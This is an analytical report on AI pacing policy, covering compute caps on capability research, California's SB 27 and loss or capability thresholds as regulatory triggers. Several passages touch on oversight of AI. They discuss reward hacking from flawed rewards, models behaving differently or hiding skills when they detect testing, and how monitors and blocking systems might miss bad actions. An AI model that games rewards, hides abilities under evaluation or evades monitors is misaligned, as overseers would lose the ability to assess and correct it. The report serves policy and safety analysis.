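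Anthropic has already done something similar with its staff's work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It drew about 15,000 model development tasks from internal records for July and used Claude to assess how far AI had taken over each kind. The approach seems workable, but an auditor would have to check the model's judgements on compute, because the company would benefit from any mistake that understated capability research.

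The plan gives an example of a company's split before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

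An outside auditor would verify the split in the company's compute, and the company would publish it, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include the method, the chip conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe around 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If capability research really used a tenth of the compute in that group, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one capability research project. If it used 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description.

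Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires. They would later move the reports to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, to give boards and chief executives a personal reason to make sure the figures are right.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. Two of their biggest concerns are research on chips outside the company's accounts and capability research under another label. Both can develop without an explicit lie, for instance if teams gradually learn which project descriptions attract questions. They argue that additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows.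 The audits would then be too imprecise to settle small violations but good enough to show whether a company has moved most of its chips to other work.

### How much a cap would slow research

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI improving itself. They think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

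Other figures suggest a delay of about the same length. Cutting research compute from 66% of the total to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. In Tadepalli's model of research progress, this would roughly halve the pace at first. But a cap on the share doesn't limit the company's total compute. If that grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months and keep growing. To slow research for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage.

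Tadepalli's model also assumes that the number of researchers stays the same. If AI agents took over most research, a company's compute would determine how many researchers it had as well as how many experiments it could run, so a cap would probably slow progress more.

A share cap treats companies unequally. Under a 15% cap, a company with three times as many chips as its rival can do three times as much research. A developer with plenty of customers can comply by shifting chips from research to serving them, while one that only does research would have to rent out 85% of its chips, use them for safety work or switch them off. The cap would also reward a company for buying more chips to serve customers, since every 100 chips it added would let it use 15 more for research.

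Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that when a cap on research compute ended, companies could move chips back to research, which would cause a burst of progress. Rules that delay the use of new models have a similar problem, because capable models build up before researchers are allowed to use them. The three authors think a burst makes a limit harmful only if it outweighs the time gained, and that a government could avoid the burst by lifting the limit gradually.

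### One week at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published partial figures on how it divides its AI research and development compute. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of that compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Both figures are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute, so they do not show how far the company was from a 15% or 20% cap. In Dean and Larsen's example, research other than capability research uses 4% of total compute before the change. That is also about 6% of research compute, so the example seems realistic in that respect.

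A single week is a small sample. A company that had just started a large training run would report a different split from one that had just finished, so a rule based on weekly figures would catch some companies and miss others because of timing. An average over several months would be fairer. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute it receives does not measure the company's total effort on safety, IT之家 reports. A team of 50 people who read through a model's reasoning for signs of deception might use less compute than one researcher testing a new training method. A required minimum for safety compute could therefore lead companies to run compute-heavy experiments of little value, though even those would keep chips away from capability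 research.

### Where safety research ends

A cap on capability research works only if companies cannot relabel that research as something else, but much AI research has more than one use. For example, a developer can use a set of difficult hacking problems to test whether a model is dangerous, and also to train a model to hack better. Training a model to flag uncertain answers makes it more honest and also a better research assistant.

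Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow progress substantially, the restriction must still do so when companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts must agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because it would let companies use the rest of their compute for safety, and because serving outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what models can do.

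They do not try to predict whether each project will improve capabilities, which they consider impossible. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and would mostly ignore activities that use little compute. If auditors still found the definition too hard to apply, it could also include narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

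If mixed projects count as capability research, a safety project that also makes models more useful would have to compete for the same 15% as projects that only make them more capable, and a company in a close race would probably cut the safety project first. The rule would then protect the safety research that is easiest to classify, which may not be the most valuable.

In August Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid most of these judgements. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for "transparent" safety work, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the safety work, with limited exceptions, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. Companies would have little reason to include their best ideas for improving models in work that rivals can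 read, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses.

The exceptions could become a problem because some safety research, such as methods for getting a model to reveal how to make a toxin, is dangerous to publish. A minimum of 25% might also be far more than safety researchers can use well. If Anthropic spent 70% of its compute on research (an assumption), 6% of that would be about 4% of its total compute.

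### California's SB 27

SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would turn several of these ideas into law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill uses spending and training compute to determine which companies and models it covers. It would limit how those companies use their compute and how soon they may use new models for research.

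Two main limits would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which Lifland and colleagues describe as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay. The leading American companies are far above that.

The first limit caps the percentage of its compute that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second is a deployment lag, the bill's version of a waiting period. For a set time after a company last changed the weights of a model above 10^25 FLOP, it could only keep training the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The company could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the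 company's architectures or training methods. Since the lag runs from the last change to the weights, researchers could presumably still use an older, unchanged copy.

The bill does not yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the lag, so it is impossible to say how strict it would be. A cap of 60% would hardly affect the company in Dean and Larsen's example, while a cap of 5% would end most of its research.

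| Provision | Details | Still blank | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cap | Maximum share of compute for frontier research | The percentage | 1 April 2027 |
| Deployment lag | Wait before a new model may help with frontier research | The length | 1 April 2027 |
| State powers | Other limits on the rate of progress; a minimum share of compute for safety | Any limits the state may set | July 2027 |
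| Independent checks | Verification of the companies' reports | | 1 October 2028 |
| Fines | Per violation per day: $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater | The share of revenue | |

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, would hold the state powers. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could allow full speed limits and even absolute limits on how capable models may become. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. That is much more often than SB 53's yearly recommendations to the legislature, but it gives broad discretion to an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes.

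Companies would have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and what staff report in surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. The surveys could reveal faster AI progress before benchmark scores do, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, through court orders and fines, and it has no criminal penalties. The size of the fines depends heavily on the share of annual revenue, which the penalty clause leaves blank. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, or about half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the legislature set the share at 1%, the company's fine for a single day would be about $670 million.

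### What the bill's supporters worry about

The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from Lifland and colleagues, who want the bill to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project about it. They think it could provide about a year of extra time, and call even that estimate quite optimistic. In August they advised governments to choose either compute rules or a limit on the models used for research. They now think the two work well together, because the cap slows progress at once and the lag matters most later, when AI systems do all the research and each generation could otherwise start building the next immediately.

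One of their two main worries is that limits beginning in April could come too late. They all expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and one co-author's median estimate is as early as May. Even an April start would be very fast for a legislature. A California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes, so the sponsors would need an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses.

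They also consider enforcement weak. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent verification of the monthly reports would become mandatory only 18 months after the cap begins, and that the state would have no power to audit until then. A second bill, AB 1, introduced on the same day, would put evaluators inside frontier companies and lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25. If both bills passed, those evaluators might be able to check the compute split much earlier.

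The bill measures compute in operations and lets each company choose how to count them. A company with several types of chip could assign research to whichever type gives the smallest reported share. Publishing one list of conversion ratios for all companies would prevent most of this.

The spending test is also weak because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company with a research budget of $4 billion could argue that it spent $3.2 billion on experiments with smaller models, so that only $800 million counted and it had no obligations under the bill. This would be easy to argue, because developers normally test ideas on small models before using them in large ones. The legislature could prevent this by counting any research meant to improve a frontier model, whatever size of model the experiments use.

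Developers could also get around the limits through outside companies. A start-up below the spending threshold could rent a frontier developer's newest model on the day it became available and use it for AI research without counting toward the developer's cap. If the developer later bought the start-up or licensed its discoveries, it would benefit from research it was not allowed to do itself.

### Opponents and industry

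The first industry responses came mostly from employees rather than companies. Mowshowitz reports that two OpenAI employees, Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao, welcomed the bills, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. The pseudonymous commentator roon, who has worked at OpenAI, liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its caps on the share of compute used for AI research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, argued that competition stops companies from adopting even basic safety practices on their own (White).

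Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. He adds in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it needs more work than AB 1. He rejects the common complaint that such rules help the leading companies by burdening their competitors, because SB 27 restricts only the leaders. His reasoning seems right for the cap and the lag.

A start-up that spent $100 million a year would be exempt regardless of the size of its model. David Sacks argued against a federal threshold of 10^25 on the grounds that the costs would fall on smaller developers (EconoTimes), and that argument therefore also has little force here.

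International competition is a more serious objection. A one-year delay, like a nine-month waiting period, could use up the American lead over China, and a single state can do little about that.

Federal law could also override the bill. The bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws could conflict with some of California's proposals, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. The new Congress meets on 3 January, before SB 27 is likely to reach a vote.

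### Whether small models defeat the lag

The supporters' other main worry is that the deployment lag exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately, while waiting to use its larger models. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably already improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the company could use under a lag of several months.

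If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a new model at the line matches one that used this much compute t years earlier:

10^25 x g^t

At the central estimate of a sixfold yearly gain, the new model would match one trained with about 2.4 x 10^25 FLOP six months earlier, or 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP nine months earlier. The exemption makes the lag ineffective if the best model the company may still use for research was trained with no more compute than that.

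The table shows how fast efficiency must improve for the exempt model to catch up within the lag, and how long catching up would take at two rates of improvement.

| Compute of the older model | Yearly gain needed, six-month lag | Yearly gain needed, nine-month lag | Time to catch up at 6x a year | Time to catch up at 36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 x 10^25 | 4x | 2.5x | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
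| 4 x 10^25 | 16x | 6.3x | 9.3 months | 4.6 months |
| 10^26 | 100x | 22x | 15 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 x 10^26 | 900x | 93x | 23 months | 11 months |

At six times a year, the exemption would make a nine-month lag ineffective only at a company whose older models were small. Some older models probably are small, since Anthropic, as quoted by backslashN, said many of its 2026 models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. If the company's best nine-month-old model had used 4 x 10^25 FLOP, a new exempt model would be almost as good. But if that older model had used 3 x 10^26 FLOP, the exempt model would be far behind it, and the lag would still hold back research.

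The sixfold estimate may now be too low. METR judged that progress at Anthropic in October was about twice as fast as in the previous period. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would rise 36-fold a year, and an exempt model would match one trained with 1.5 x 10^26 FLOP nine months earlier. That would support Lifland and colleagues' claim for most of Anthropic's models. But METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which corresponds to a yearly gain of anywhere from tenfold to more than 200-fold. METR also assessed overall progress, not training efficiency alone.

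The exemption could be more damaging than the table suggests. The small model needs to match the older one only at AI research, so its developer could leave out most other subjects and spend nearly all of the 10^25 FLOP on code, mathematics and experiments. The developer could also train the small model on answers from the company's newest large model. The lag forbids using the large model's output to materially improve frontier training methods, but training a small exempt model might not count. On the other hand, some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones, which would make small models slower to catch up. A lag that worked would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

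The exemption matters more as the lag gets longer. With a 90-day lag, the top of Amodei's range, and a sixfold yearly gain, an exempt model would match only an older model trained with about 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP, which is probably less than most recent frontier models used. The exemption would therefore do little to weaken a short lag, but a short lag would slow research only slightly. A long lag would slow research much more without the exemption. With it, at a company whose older models used 4 x 10^25 FLOP, extending the lag beyond about nine months would not slow research any further.

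Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If the legislature removed it, the lag would also delay the many minor models that a large company trains for tasks such as filtering data, even though none of them could do research by itself. A narrower rule would exempt a new model only if it was no better at AI research than the best model the company could already use. The model's size would no longer matter, but someone would have to test every model for which a company claimed the exemption.

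## Measuring the model instead of its inputs

An exemption based on how good a model is at AI research, rather than on its training compute, would require someone to measure the model itself. Such measures avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a model that improves through better algorithms also scores higher. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about which measure a limit on AI development should use, and both published figures that developers normally keep secret.

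### Pretraining loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss measures how well those probabilities predict text the model has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes calculating it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

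Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a computer program probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so it is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.15. The model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and people in this debate use the two words almost interchangeably.

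Loss falls whether a developer uses more chips or better methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's real abilities far better than total training compute does, though he opposes using it as the sole basis for a limit.

### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from that month. OpenAI tested all of them on the same sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to about 48%.

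Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

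He chooses loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and reaches its limit more slowly than benchmark scores do. It may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI's proposal for "common limits" on training does not specify a first limit or who would enforce it. OpenAI employees soon said the proposal was not meant to be a specific rule, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

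### How fast loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as 4 to 10 times.

If the faster rate continued from November's 0.732, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 in February or March 2027. At the slower rate, it would get there between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Developers who wanted to agree on a limit before anyone reached that range would have a few months in the first case and more than a year in the second.

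The test data is a reason for caution. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledges its sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. The newer method generally uses fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress but would not explain the fall in 2026.

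The break could also have a fairly ordinary explanation, which is a backlog of research. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 is hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

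Anthropic's figures partly support this explanation. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. Each company uses its own test data and units, so their losses are not comparable, but the changes in speed are. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's pretraining progress doubled in speed, while OpenAI's sped up sevenfold. Much of OpenAI's acceleration therefore seems to be specific to OpenAI.

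### What loss misses

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in his reply to Pachocki. He first objects that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compares OpenAI's losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
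|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score more than 15 points apart. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) points out that a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Among Anthropic's models, an internal one from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower capability score (175.8 against 177.4).

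In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This affects filters as well as limits. A regulator could reasonably examine every model with a very low loss, but could not safely exempt a model because its loss was high.

Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the challenges for his proposal, and they are part of the reason he would also use other measurements. The objection is therefore strong against a limit based only on loss, but much weaker against his proposal.

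### How a developer could raise its loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or let the format of its training data become less like that of the test. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss.

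Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. The researchers suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden.

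An auditor may also be unable to tell whether a change is meant to game the test. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. Either could change the model's loss on the standard test, and the company would not have to lie about anything.

Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though a company could easily do it by deliberately sabotaging its result on a known dataset. That may be true if developers only have to report the loss. Kaplan's point is more convincing if regulators set a limit on it, since a company close to the limit would have a strong reason to prefer whichever training method gives the worse result.

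### Comparing companies

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes it harder to apply one limit to all their models. In the example above, the model gave the whole three-token passage a probability of 10%. Suppose another company's model gives the passage the same probability but splits it into four tokens. The logarithms still add up to 2.3, but the average per token falls from 0.77 to 0.58. The second model appears to predict better, though both predicted the passage equally well.

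According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. An easy correction is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. If the passage has 12 characters, both models have a loss of 0.19 per character.

The companies would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's sample comes from its private code. Anthropic cannot use that code, and OpenAI's models may be unusually good at predicting it. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The set would have to stay secret, because a company that obtained it could train its model to do worse on it.

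### What a limit on loss would encourage

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning. A company could start from a smaller pretrained model and do much more reinforcement learning on it, or even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to seek high scores in ways its developers did not intend. As evidence, he cites automated tests for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through the later training stages at the same time. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst, at 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67.

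He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. Even without this problem, four models from one company would not prove much.

OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitoring models to improve too. Both dangers seem real. The case for limiting only pretraining depends partly on which is larger, and nobody has shown that yet.

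It is also uncertain how much companies could still achieve under such a limit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn about three bits of information per token late in pretraining, but may learn less than one bit per 10,000 tokens in reinforcement learning on long tasks that it either passes or fails. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning therefore makes models very skilled in the areas they are trained on but adds less general ability. This would not do much to reassure people worried about models doing AI research, which relies heavily on programming, one of the areas where companies train hardest. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training.

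They still support a limit on loss, though they think other pacing measures would be better. Besides the risk of gaming, they worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods and stockpile them. A rival could steal the methods, or the company could catch up very quickly when the limit ended. They would favour the limit much more if it also covered pretraining research. They think leaving out reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because companies could add other limits once they had accepted the first.

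### How a capability index works

Kaplan would rather rely on measures of the finished model. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which uses the common scale for models and benchmarks that Ho and colleagues developed. The formula behind it is:

benchmark score = σ(slope x (capability - difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100% and equals 50% when capability and difficulty are the same. Each benchmark has its own slope, which shows how sharply scores rise as models improve. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known results.

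Two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 would be about eleven months apart at the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the most advanced models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 12% and 50%, which clearly separates them. With a difficulty of 0.5 and the same slope, both score above 99%, so it is almost impossible to tell from the scores which is better.

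The index is therefore only as useful as its hardest benchmarks, which researchers understand least. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so its difficulty is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. When researchers add new results and repeat the calculation, older models' scores can also change. A law that set a threshold of, say, 180 would have to specify a version of the index and who may replace that version.

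### Why a capability score is a difficult legal trigger

A single number also hides specialised skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A model that is average overall but unusually good at virology could stay below a general threshold, so regulators would need separate tests for such abilities.

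Scores depend on how hard the testers try. Some of the results behind the index come from outside sources that gave different models different tools and instructions. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a limit of 178 would have restricted only Fable 5.2, possibly because of the difference in setup.

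The index also did not rise correspondingly faster when OpenAI made sudden progress in pretraining. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this was because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, testers would have to specify how long a model may work on each question, because a model that does well in short tests might gain much less than another from more time.

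A model might also behave well, or hide a dangerous skill, because it detects that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, in which case testers would underestimate the dangers of the most capable models.

Kaplan argues that a company would find a capability score harder to game than loss, since it would have to make its product worse or lie about the result. This is persuasive for a model the company sells, but less so for one used only inside the company, which could give the regulator results from a basic setup while its own researchers use a much better one. Outside testers would need access to the same setup as the staff.

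A capability limit cannot prevent a developer from building a model that exceeds it, because a final score exists only after reinforcement learning. It can only restrict what happens to the model afterwards. Anthropic's unreleased November model already scores 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, and a regulator that wanted to stop its use in AI research would need a rule on internal use.

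A company's version of an index may also differ from the public one. *Epoch AI*, a set of outside notes on the organisation, reports that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores.

### How much AI research AI does

A regulator could measure how models change the work of building the next ones, rather than what the models can do. Anthropic's automation index does this with a scale from AL0, where AI has no role in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Work counts as AI-led if a model does most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise.

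Anthropic sorted its sample of about 15,000 tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, but it wasn't fully autonomous on any of the measured work.

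A rise that large in six months is probably not just an error in the ratings, but the exact figure is weak evidence because two copies of Claude are likely to make similar mistakes, such as overlooking decisions that people made in conversation. The index also does not measure speed. If the AI-led work had taken 26% of everyone's time and Claude now did it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, provided nothing else changed. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people spend a long time checking what Claude does.

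A legal limit on the index would be easy to evade. A company could keep people nominally in charge of tasks that AI does almost entirely, which would move those tasks down a level on the index. Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators monitor the index, which would help with honest mistakes and might discourage this relabelling.

The company also measures how it oversees its AI agents. An automatic system checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Numbers like these could contribute to a milestone of the kind Pachocki wants, but a low rate of blocked actions can mean either that the agents behave well or that the system misses many bad actions. Someone would have to plant bad actions and count how many the system catches to find out which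 is true.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment examined how much all this help was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as the earlier trend. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about how to combine that evidence.

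A doubling in the pace of AI progress does not show that AI caused the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page by a pseudonymous writer, separates the public capability scores by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. At that time, AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups could have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic adopting it later.

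Anthropic's automation index fits this reading quite well. Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, after the trend had changed, so AI-led work can hardly have started the change. Claude might still have sped up research as an assistant, and AI-led work could have sustained the pace later in the year. A regulator who wants to know whether AI research is becoming self-sustaining needs to measure both how fast the research is moving and how much of it is automated, since neither measure alone can identify the cause of a change in pace.

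### The five tests applied

The table scores each measure as it stands in December 2026.

| Measure | Follows capability | Available in time | Outsiders can check it | Hard to game | Survives better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Fair: misses reinforcement learning | Good: before the later training stages | Poor: private test data | Poor | Fair: works until companies change what pretraining predicts |
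| Capability index | Good in general, poor for specialised skills | Poor for stopping training, fair for controlling use | Fair for public models, poor for internal ones | Fair | Fair: needs a steady supply of harder tests |
| Automation index | Poor: measures how work is done | Fair: can show a trend before the next model exists | Poor: internal records, rated by Claude | Poor | Poor: cannot rise above 100%, however fast research becomes |
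| Outside assessment | Good, with wide uncertainty | Fair: slow, but can cover unreleased models | Fair: the assessor sees more than the public | Fair | Good: assessors can change their methods |

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Evaluators based inside each company would check the results. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to have such evaluators.

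Using several measures would close some gaps. A rule that applied to any model with a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3, although neither measure alone would have covered both. The rule would still have missed o1, which scored 142.5. A score threshold of 140 would have included o1, but regulators would have had to choose it before they knew such a model was coming.
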